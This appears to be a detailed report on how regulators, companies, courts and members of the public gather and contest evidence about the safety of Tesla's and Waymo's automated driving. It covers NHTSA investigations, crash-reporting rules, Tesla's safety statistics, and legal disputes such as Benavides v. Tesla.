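| Subject | Evidence at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | More than 300 reports | Closed in July 2026 |
| Summon, a parking feature | Reports of crashes | Closed in April 2026 |
| FSD in poor visibility | Four company crash reports | Upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 |

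The braking case had by far the most reports. NHTSA opened it in 2022 because owners said their cars slowed suddenly for no apparent reason. It covered 695,000 vehicles and stayed at the first formal stage for more than four years. NHTSA then closed it, citing a "low demonstrated hazard" (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

Everyone in a car notices when it brakes hard on an empty road, and many find it frightening, so owners probably report this fault more readily than most other faults. But the braking usually causes a crash only if another car is following too closely. Even if the many complaints were accurate, NHTSA could therefore have been right that the fault wasn't dangerous enough to pursue.

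Tesla's Summon feature lets an owner call the car across a car park with nobody inside. NHTSA opened a case on the latest version, Actually Smart Summon, in January 2025. It had found 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, by the time it closed the case, according to Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents*. The cars mostly hit parking gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards, and nobody was hurt. In at least two crashes, snow was blocking the cameras and the software didn't detect this.

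Unlike most collections of user reports, this one came with a rough count of how often people used the feature. NHTSA wrote that a "fraction of 1%" of millions of Summon sessions had led to an incident. If "millions" means at least 2 million, 159 incidents is at most one per 12,600 sessions.

That calculation assumes that NHTSA knew about every incident, which is unlikely, because an owner who scrapes a bollard may just pay for the repair. But even if only 1% of incidents had reached the agency, there would have been 15,900, or about 0.8% of 2 million sessions, which is still a fraction of 1%. The conclusion that serious harm was rare is even more secure, since an injury is harder to overlook than a scratch. In this case, the reports were incomplete but good enough for NHTSA's decision.

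Tesla also released six software updates in 2025 that dealt with blocked cameras, moving gates and object detection. NHTSA considered these adequate and didn't seek a recall. Owners get a repair quickly this way, but a recall would have required Tesla to report how many cars had received it. NHTSA added that closing the case didn't rule out a defect and that it could take further action.

The poor-visibility case is the furthest along of the three, and it includes no owner complaints. It concerns sun glare, fog, dust and other conditions that make it hard for FSD's cameras to see. FSD is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash.

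Owners may have filed no complaints because the fault had no effect they could notice. A driver can see a car run a red light, but if the software stops detecting vehicles ahead while the road is clear, the drive seems normal. Owner complaints are therefore a particularly poor guide to faults in the parts of a system that are supposed to detect when it has reached its limits.

Investigators learned much more from company data in this case. In Tesla's answers, they found additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. They also learned that Tesla had started developing an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

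NHTSA took 17 months to upgrade the case, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It sent Tesla another set of questions on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of them. There has been no recall so far.

### School buses with their own cameras

US traffic normally has to wait when a school bus stops for children with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. A video of a Waymo passing a stopped bus led NHTSA to open an investigation in late 2025. The NTSB opened its own several months later, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

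This case developed differently from the Tesla ones because outsiders had more than a video to show; they also had systematic counts, from school bus cameras, of Waymos that had driven past the buses. These cameras also work the same way before and after a software update.

The counts leave out the Waymos that stopped correctly, but reviewing the same cameras' ordinary footage could show those too. Suppose the footage showed 400 Waymos meeting a stopped bus, and 20 of them went past. The violation rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If 4 out of 400 went past after an update, the rate would be 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 2.5%. That drop would be good evidence of an improvement on those bus routes, and calculating it wouldn't require Waymo's logs.

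Electrek contrasted Waymo's voluntary recall, filed within weeks, with Tesla's extensions. The comparison is a little unfair because Waymo runs its own fleet, and whether a car passed a bus is much easier to determine than whether a human driver had time to intervene. The bus cameras probably also helped, since a company has little to gain from disputing a violation that a school district has on video. They also let the district check whether the recall worked.

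### Petitions and the school-zone videos

NHTSA doesn't have to act on a complaint, but it has to grant or deny a petition. Under federal rules (49 CFR Part 552), any interested person can petition for a defect investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition to decide (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). It then either opens a formal investigation or publishes its reasons for denying the petition.

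In practice a decision can take much longer. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that NHTSA denied a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas on 4 December 2026, after considering it for about three and a half years, since June 2023. The petitioner wanted NHTSA to recall an estimated 2.2 million vehicles, which is not the number with a problem.

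The petitioner theorized that an electronics flaw made the cars accelerate. NHTSA compared this theory with owners' complaints and information from Tesla, and found no basis for linking the theory to the complaints. It thought the likely cause of the incidents it reviewed was driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

More complaints of the same kind wouldn't have helped the petitioner much. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may believe it was the brake, and would then describe the event much as a driver whose car accelerated by itself would. Investigators couldn't tell the two apart from even a thousand such accounts, but pedal data from a few cars might let them. Earlier in 2026, NHTSA also denied a petition that blamed the design of Tesla's controls for drivers pressing the wrong pedal. After reviewing information from the petitioner and Tesla, it concluded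 that the conditions described didn't indicate a safety defect.

A newer petition depends almost entirely on user-recorded evidence. The petitioner claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supports this with links to three social media videos. NHTSA received the petition on 23 September 2026 and opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents, none with a crash. Three are the videos, and the fourth comes from the agency's own complaints. The petition also has a complaint number, so it may itself be the fourth incident.

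The claim is easier to check than most. A school-zone limit normally applies only at certain times, so each video has to show where the car was, that the lower limit was in force, and how fast the car was going. Footage from inside the car could show all three if it includes the sign and the speed on the display. It is also easier to tell who was driving than it was in Katy, because no customer sits at the wheel of a robotaxi.

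If the videos pass these checks, they will show that the cars can speed in school zones. Videos from the Austin launch in 2025 had already shown robotaxis speeding elsewhere. The videos can't show how often the cars speed, and the size of the fleet is also uncertain. NHTSA estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, but Lambert suspects this includes cars Tesla has registered but not put into service. In June, volunteers who track the fleet counted only a few dozen active cars. If the true number is closer to that, three incidents are much more worrying.

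Tesla could probably measure how often its cars speed in active school zones. The cars track their position and speed in order to drive, so records of every trip through these zones would show how many were too fast. NHTSA could request records of all these trips, instead of only the ones that somebody complained about, as it did in the FSD case. A researcher could also stand outside a school with a speed gun and record the speed of every robotaxi that passes.

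Judging by the earlier cases, the three videos probably won't be enough to decide the matter. User evidence can lead NHTSA to open a case, but it seldom determines the outcome. The agency closed the Summon case based on severity, the number of sessions and software updates, and it rejected the acceleration petition after getting information from Tesla. The bus cameras come closest to an exception, and they were recording before anyone knew there was a problem.

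NHTSA had not announced a decision on the school-zone petition by early December 2026. The 120 days run out around 21 January 2027.

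## Crash reports and safety statistics from companies

Companies had to submit 11 of the 58 reports behind NHTSA's case on traffic violations. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes, even if nobody filmed them or complained, so it is the main alternative to user evidence. The order applies to 106 named companies and not to individual owners, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

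### Which crashes count

A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road in the United States and the automation was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. It also has to be serious enough, and the bar is lower for an ADS than for driver assistance:

| Outcome | Driver assistance (Level 2) | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Within five days | Within five days |
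| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Within five days |
| Only lesser property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, in most cases |

The last row covers crashes where the damage probably exceeds $1,000, where the automated car was the only vehicle involved, or where it hit something instead of being hit. This excludes, for example, a human driver lightly bumping a stationary robotaxi.

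A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes and causes two other cars to collide. The company has five days to report a crash after getting notice of it from any source, including a news report or a customer's email. It has to report even if it hasn't verified the facts.

The current rules come from the order's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025. The biggest change for driver assistance was that a crash no longer counts just because a vehicle needed towing, and the biggest for robotaxis was the $1,000 threshold. The amendment also dropped a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes and no longer requires more than one company to report the same crash. A fall in reports in mid-2025 may reflect these new rules. Crashes with airbag deployments are safer for comparing reports from before and after the change, because they counted under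 both versions.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports and 5,400 ADS crashes a year, even though far more cars have driver assistance. One reason is that companies have to report much smaller crashes for an ADS.

### The 2026 renewal

Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office (OMB) to collect information like this. The previous approval ran for three years from March 2023. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed renewing it for another three years and received 14 comments.

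Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported the renewal but wanted fewer redactions and a stronger duty on companies to find out about crashes. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, also backed extending the order for three more years. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), opposed renewing the order in its current form. It wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems from the order and to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation.

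The association argued that NHTSA would still learn about driver assistance from owner complaints and other reports. The poor-visibility case is a good counterexample, because NHTSA opened and upgraded it without any owner complaints.

Its argument about the time reporting takes is better. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and about 19,200 hours a year across the industry, but companies also have to examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable. From 2018 to 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year under a separate rule. If checking each one took an hour, the total would nearly double, but it would still average only about 340 hours per company.

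In May 2026 NHTSA rejected the proposed changes and submitted the order to the OMB unchanged. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for confusion about which of them is in control. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would give both sides another chance to argue for changes. Reporting has continued, and by November the published data included crashes from September.

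### What the reports leave out

Some commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses, but it refused because of the extra work for companies. Companies therefore don't have to report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of such interference, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). That pattern would have been hard to discover from crash reports alone.

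Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can demand mileage when it investigates a company, as it did with FSD, but everyone else has to estimate it, as Fortune did for the Austin robotaxis.

Company reports also miss crashes that the company never hears about. NHTSA warns that a carmaker whose cars automatically transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other learns of 30, the first will look three times as dangerous.

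Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system, from a social media post two weeks later. It heard about another, in Philadelphia, a month after it happened, when federal investigators called. Consumer Reports notes that Ford was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed that program to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. That seems right, since the current rule gives companies little reason to find out about them.

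Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla is the only company that regularly does this, according to a letter two senators sent to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

For example, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Model Y that left a Missouri highway. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covered three similar cases. The public can learn that automation was on and that someone died, but not whether the driver was pressing the accelerator, as in Katy. NHTSA receives the full text, so the redactions mainly affect outside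 researchers, journalists and victims' families.

Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote employee was driving when the car crashed, although Tesla had reported its automated system as "verified engaged" each time. In two of them, only Tesla's written description of the crash mentioned the remote driver. Without it, a researcher would blame the software for a human's steering. But in four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the employee took over, so the software had already failed in a different way.

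### Late reports from Tesla

Reports can also arrive too late to be much use as a warning. On 19 August 2025 NHTSA opened a review, AQ25002, of reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 report numbers. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch.

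Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to check the cause, whether any reports were still missing, and whether those it had received were complete.

If the crash data never reached Tesla, the deadlines may not have started, but if the data arrived and nobody processed it, Tesla may have broken the rules. Either way, anyone who counted Tesla's crashes in the meantime got a number that was too low. Researchers can reduce this error by sorting crashes by the month they happened, instead of the month NHTSA received the report, and by treating the latest months as incomplete.

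### How Tesla calculates its safety rate

Companies know how far their cars drive, so they can calculate crash rates that NHTSA's public data can't provide. In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief described a car on FSD as "10x safer". That November Elon Musk showed shareholders a chart in which cars on FSD had 85% fewer crashes, which would make FSD about seven times as safe.

Tesla's figures from early 2026, as reported by Electrek and in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), were:

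| Type of driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla using FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 855,000 |
| US average | 660,000 |

By these figures, a Tesla on FSD goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. But a Tesla with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, goes 3.3 times as far as the average vehicle even when a human is driving, so FSD doesn't explain that part of the difference. A Tesla on FSD goes 2.4 times as far as a human-driven Tesla with those features.

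In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of these statistics, which Carrier Management reprinted. Eleven traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method, and ten of them considered the results misleading marketing. The main problems were:

- **Crash definition.** Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint had deployed, but for the US average it counted crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many of those are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared airbag crashes on both sides, and the factor of 10 fell to about three. That calculation used Tesla's older figures, which combined FSD with Autopilot.
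- **Comparison group.** The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8. Newer cars of all brands tend to have better safety features.
- **Road type.** Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose everyone crashes four times as often per mile off the highway. A driver who does 60% of their miles on highways will then go about 40% farther between crashes than one who does 30%, without driving any better.
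- **Time window.** Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, compared with 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. At 60 mph, that is the last 440 feet instead of the last half mile.

Tesla said its five-second window is meant to include crashes where the driver takes over or the system switches itself off shortly before impact, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. The window will catch many of those crashes. But if a driver takes over from a confused car and crashes ten seconds later, the crash won't count against FSD. A 30-second window would count that crash, but it would also count crashes that the driver caused without any help from the software. Tesla could easily publish figures for both windows.

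Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions, but it argues on its website that the tow-away data is the closest federal match to its major collisions, because another database consists mostly of milder crashes. That is a reasonable argument for using the tow-away data, but this data also shows in which crashes airbags deployed, so Tesla could have used that count.

Tesla now gives separate crash rates for highway and non-highway driving. The federal data has no matching breakdown, so Tesla estimated one for the US average using the pattern of crashes in its own manually driven cars. Those two US figures therefore depend partly on how Tesla owners drive.

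Unreported crashes may bias the comparison against Tesla, because leaving them out of the US average makes human drivers look safer than they are. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. They probably do hear about most crashes that require a tow truck.

Tesla's best argument is that FSD also does well compared with other Teslas. This comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age and uses the same crash definition. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile on FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road, so highway driving alone can't explain the result.

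But drivers still choose when to use FSD. They may switch it off for a difficult junction or in heavy rain, which leaves the harder driving in the manual group. And because a human is supervising, the FSD figures don't measure how the software would perform alone. A fairer test would compare all the driving of owners who have FSD, whether it is on or off, with the same people's driving before they got it. If FSD prevents crashes, they should have fewer crashes overall. Tesla presumably has the data to do this.

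The federal reports allow a rough check of the FSD figure itself. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026. FSD mileage grew from about 14 million miles a day at the start of the year to 29 million in late April. If it stayed at that level, owners drove about 7 billion miles over the nine months, or 7.4 million per airbag crash. That is no worse than Tesla's figure of 5.3 million, even though the count includes crashes on Autopilot. The most doubtful part of Tesla's claim is therefore the baseline it compares FSD with. But the check isn't independent, because both figures depend on Tesla knowing about the crashes, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data.

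In 2022, Tesla revised several years of crash rates, partly because it had counted some reports twice (Goodall, 2023, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*). Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders have little chance of finding such errors.

### Who checks the claim

In their letter of 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated most of these criticisms and asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's figures. They also wanted companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and incidents without a crash, along with the data and method behind any public safety claim.

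NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). It had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which handles misleading advertising. The FTC declined to comment.

Tesla also used similar statistics abroad. A Tesla manager told Swedish regulators that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. That number is based on the assumption that Teslas on FSD replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles. The Swedish agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

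### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo's comparison avoids several of these problems. The company reports far fewer injury crashes for its driverless cars than for human drivers in similar conditions.

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the roads and neighbourhoods its cars drive through. It uses the same outcomes for both, such as airbag deployments or serious injuries. Carrier Management also says that Waymo discusses the shortcomings of its data and publishes in peer-reviewed journals with outside researchers. Waymo's cars have no driver who could switch the system off before a difficult junction and take over.

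This makes Waymo's result much more convincing than Tesla's, but Waymo is studying its own product, and the size of the benefit it reports depends on how well it has matched its cars with human drivers. David Zipper argued in a January 2026 Bloomberg article, which the senators cite, that it was still unclear whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to say much about deaths. Waymo's injury figures are therefore much stronger evidence than its data on deaths.

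A low crash rate doesn't rule out other kinds of bad driving. Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses or block fire engines.

### Why companies don't share more

Researchers could check these claims more easily if companies released their records of crashes and near misses. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of autonomous driving companies who worked with such data. They found that the main obstacle to sharing was a lack of incentives rather than tools.

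One reason was that a useful dataset takes a lot of effort to assemble and can reveal how a company's models work. Sharing could be politically difficult even between teams in the same company. The interviewees also regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, not as something that belongs to the public.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the views are consistent with how companies behave, since most share little beyond what the law requires. The competitive argument is more persuasive for a carefully labelled set of near misses than for a basic description of a crash, which police often record anyway.

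Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared virtual platform of dangerous road situations. One company could describe a cyclist emerging from behind a bus in low sun, for example, and others could test their software on that scene. No company would have to reveal how its system had responded. This could make cars safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders calculate a failure rate.

### What each source catches

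| Event | Company crash report | User recording |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi hits a pole at night with nobody around | Yes | Unlikely |
| Driver-assistance crash where the airbag deploys | Yes, if the company learns of it | Sometimes |
| Driver-assistance crash where the car only needs towing | No | Sometimes |
| Car runs a red light and hits nothing | No | Sometimes |
| Robotaxi blocks an ambulance | No | Likely on a busy street |

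Companies have private records of many of the events in the last three rows. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that one team reviewed footage of near misses with pedestrians, and that managers restricted access to it. Reuters didn't see the footage.

User recordings seem to matter even to Tesla, which has millions of cars recording footage. According to four former employees, the company often started new projects in response to news stories or social media posts. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Engineers probably have more trouble knowing what footage to look for than collecting it, and a public clip can show them.

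A recording can also help fill gaps in official crash data. Since notice can come from any source, a bystander who emails a company a video of a serious robotaxi crash may start the company's five-day reporting deadline. Sending the video directly is safer than only posting it online, because the company can't then say it never saw the video.

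## How companies contest and restrict user evidence

Companies often dispute user recordings and sometimes try to stop people from posting them. Releasing a vehicle log can correct a false accusation against the software, while a non-disclosure agreement or a threat to sue only reduces the number of accusations, whether true or false.

### When the company is right

In July, the NTSB confirmed Tesla's early account of the Katy crash, as Covering Katy noted. Tesla is a formal party to the investigation, so the confirmation isn't entirely independent, but investigators downloaded the car's data themselves.

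When help arrived at the 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, nobody was behind the wheel. The NTSB later explained that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact (Fortune, 2023). By then, the story that the car had no driver had been around for almost two years.

Sometimes a recording supports the company's account. When a video of a fatal crash in China went viral in November 2022, Tesla said the car's data showed no sign that the driver had braked and that the brake lights stayed off in the video, Fortune (2022) reported. Anyone can check the brake lights without trusting Tesla's data. They aren't conclusive, because a faulty pedal sensor could keep the lights off and also keep the braking out of the log.

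Companies also have good reasons to keep some data private. Cabin video shows passengers' faces, location data can reveal where they live, and a record of what the software detected and planned could help a competitor. But these reasons only justify limiting who sees the data, since a regulator or an expert bound by a court order can examine it without publishing it.

### Tester agreements and a fired employee

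Tesla first gave FSD to a small group of customers in October 2020. Most were investors, avid fans or YouTubers, according to WhichCar, and they had to accept a non-disclosure agreement. Vice obtained a copy in 2021. In it, Tesla asked testers to be selective about what they posted, saying that many people wanted the company to fail.

In October 2021, NHTSA ordered Tesla to hand over its agreements with testers. The agency relies on consumers' reports to find defects, and NHTSA (2021) called any agreement that might discourage testers from reporting to it "unacceptable". It also objected to limits on what testers could say in public, because investigators use public statements too. Tesla had to state whether ordinary Autopilot owners faced similar terms, and it risked a penalty of up to $22,992 a day if it didn't answer fully.

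Elon Musk admitted around the same time that many testers were ignoring the agreement, and later hinted that it was no longer in effect. NHTSA doesn't appear to have fined Tesla over the agreement. The order was part of an Autopilot investigation that led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023.

Tesla had more control over its own staff. In February 2022 it fired John Bernal, an Autopilot employee who ran a YouTube channel called AI Addict. Bernal had posted a video of his own Model 3 hitting a bollard, apparently the first confirmed crash with FSD, according to The Drive's *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube*. Tesla gave no specific reasons in writing. Notebookcheck's *Tesla fires employee for posting genuine driver assist bungles on YouTube* reports that Bernal said the company told him verbally that the channel broke its policy and was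 a conflict of interest.

Bernal denied breaking any policy and said he made the videos in his own time with software he had paid for. Tesla also cut off FSD in his car, according to Industrial Distribution's *Tesla Employee Fired for Tech Reviews on YouTube*.

Neither the dismissal nor the loss of access is evidence that the bollard video was wrong, though an employer can reasonably worry about an employee who publishes reviews of its unfinished product. US law protects carmakers' employees who report defects to their employer or the Department of Transportation, but it doesn't explicitly cover posting videos on YouTube. An employee with similar footage would be safer sending it to NHTSA before posting it.

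### The Dawn Project's test video

In August 2022 the Dawn Project, a campaign group, ran a television advertisement in which a Tesla hit a child-sized mannequin. The group said FSD was driving. Dan O'Dowd, who founded the group and paid for the test, also owns Green Hills Software. Carscoops notes that the company makes operating systems for cars and so could be seen as a competitor of Tesla.

In *Cease and Desist* (2022), a letter to O'Dowd, Tesla demanded that the group remove the video and publish a retraction within 24 hours. Tesla also demanded that O'Dowd disclose who had funded the tests and which regulators had endorsed them. It called the tests "seriously deceptive and likely fraudulent" and made two main arguments.

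One of Tesla's objections was that FSD had been off for at least part of the test, which would make the video weak evidence about FSD. Tesla cited an Electrek article based on The Dawn Project's own footage. Electrek had also argued that FSD couldn't have been on because it needs map data and the test took place on a closed course. According to Fortune (2022), The Dawn Project gave Electrek a sworn statement that the driver had activated FSD as the owner's manual instructs.

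Tesla's letter included no data from the car. A log, or a repeat of the test with both sides present, would have been much better evidence than the article or the sworn statement.

Tesla also argued that its cars had avoided child dummies in tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. This argument is weaker because the institute tested automatic emergency braking with dummies crossing the road. A car can pass that test even if its version of FSD fails to stop for a mannequin in its lane.

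O'Dowd's business is a good reason to check how the group ran the test, but not to ignore the result. Tesla also had a financial interest in the outcome. O'Dowd refused to take the video down, and Tesla doesn't appear to have sued.

### Lawsuits against owners in China

Tesla sued at least six car owners, six bloggers and two media outlets in China over four years, according to an Associated Press review published in early 2025 (CBS News, *Tesla has sued customers and journalists in China*). It won all 11 cases for which the AP could find a verdict.

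One of the owners was Zhang Yazhou, whose father crashed her Model 3 in February 2021 and said the brakes had failed. Police blamed him for following too closely. Tesla refused Zhang's request for all the data from before the crash. In April she climbed onto a Tesla at the Shanghai auto show and shouted about the brakes, and onlookers' phone videos of the protest went viral.

Under pressure from regulators, Tesla then published the data, along with the car's identification number. Tesla said the car had been going nearly 120 km/h and the brakes had worked. Zhang lost two lawsuits against Tesla, one for invading her privacy and one over an executive's suggestion that someone was behind her protest.

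Tesla sued Zhang too, saying she had deliberately spread false information that damaged its brand. In May 2024 a Shanghai court ordered her to apologize and pay about $23,000.

Tesla may well be right about the brakes. Publishing the data let outsiders examine it, although Zhang couldn't confirm that it was complete. The lawsuit added no evidence about the car. Zhang lost partly because she couldn't prove that the brakes had failed, and Tesla held the data she would have needed.

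Another owner, Chen Junyi, hit a dozen cars in a car park in 2020 and said the brakes had failed. A technical review found that the car had been accelerating. Chen apologized after a court ordered it, then retracted the apology a month later, saying the words weren't his own. A court-ordered apology is poor evidence that an owner was wrong, though the technical review is decent evidence that Chen was.

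Tesla also won nearly 90% of the 81 civil judgments the AP found in cases owners brought over safety, quality or contracts. The Shanghai High People's Court rightly said that winning doesn't prove special treatment. Drivers who pressed the wrong pedal should lose. But two Shanghai journalists told the AP about an unwritten rule against critical coverage of Tesla, so some accurate complaints probably never reach the public.

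Zhang was appealing the judgment when the AP published its review. Feng Shiming, a blogger and Tesla owner, was also appealing a court order to pay $34,200 for writing about alleged brake failures. The AP found no public case of Tesla suing a US customer for speaking out.

### Answers that only the regulator can read

On 23 June 2025, the day NHTSA contacted Tesla about the Austin robotaxi videos, Tesla asked the agency to keep secret its answers to earlier questions about the robotaxi service's safety. Tesla said the answers were confidential business information, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos*. NHTSA had sent the questions, including one about how the cars would cope with poor weather, before the launch, so Tesla wasn't withholding an explanation of Rob Maurer's wrong-lane drive.

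US law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, but the company has to justify the request. NHTSA doesn't seem to have announced a decision on Tesla's request to keep its answers confidential. The agency can read the answers either way, so withholding them mainly affects people outside it who want to compare the cars' behaviour with what Tesla promised. If the public knew that Tesla had told NHTSA its cars slow down in heavy glare, for example, a clip of one failing to do so would be much more informative.

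Secrecy can also hurt the company. The robotaxi crash descriptions that Tesla redacted for months turned out to be mostly favourable to its software.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

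The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data about what its cameras and software had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed it had arrived, and the car marked its own copy for deletion. But when lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family requested the crash data in 2023, Tesla couldn't find the snapshot in its indexes and concluded that the car had never sent one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

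The lawyers recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024 and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger an update that overwrote the data. He worked from a copy and within minutes found key crash data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

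An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy of the data on the company's central database. Tesla's lawyer said the company had been "clumsy". Judge Beth Bloom found Tesla negligent, but saw too little evidence that it had withheld or tried to destroy the data on purpose. She ordered Tesla to pay the cost of recovering the data.

Both sides used the snapshot at the trial. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away, or 1.9 seconds at 62 mph, and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or 1.3 seconds. The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla argued that he would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching.

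Hard braking from 62 mph takes about 160 feet, not including the driver's reaction time. A driver who looked up when the car first detected the SUV would probably still have hit it. Tesla's argument therefore depends on what McGee could have seen earlier. According to the victims' lawyers, a separate log showed that the radar had detected the SUV from over 350 feet away. A driver would then have had about 2 seconds to react and still stop.

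In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in July asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber (2026) lists the case as pending.

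Tesla also objected to evidence about other Autopilot crashes. US courts normally allow such evidence only if the earlier accidents were "substantially similar". Bloom applied a looser test to crashes in an NHTSA report and let the jury use them only to decide whether Tesla knew about the problem, not whether there was a defect. Tesla (2025) argued that these crashes had probably influenced the jury's award anyway.

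The Tesla crashes all involved an inattentive driver on Autopilot hitting something in the car's path, but they could have had different causes. A looser test of similarity seems reasonable if the crashes are used only to show that Tesla knew drivers weren't paying attention. Lawyers who want to show a jury a collection of user clips would also face the problem that the failures could have had different causes.

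In a separate Florida case about a fatal crash, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had willfully or deliberately disregarded two court orders, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of testing documents four days before the hearing. Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, reports that the documents' format made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

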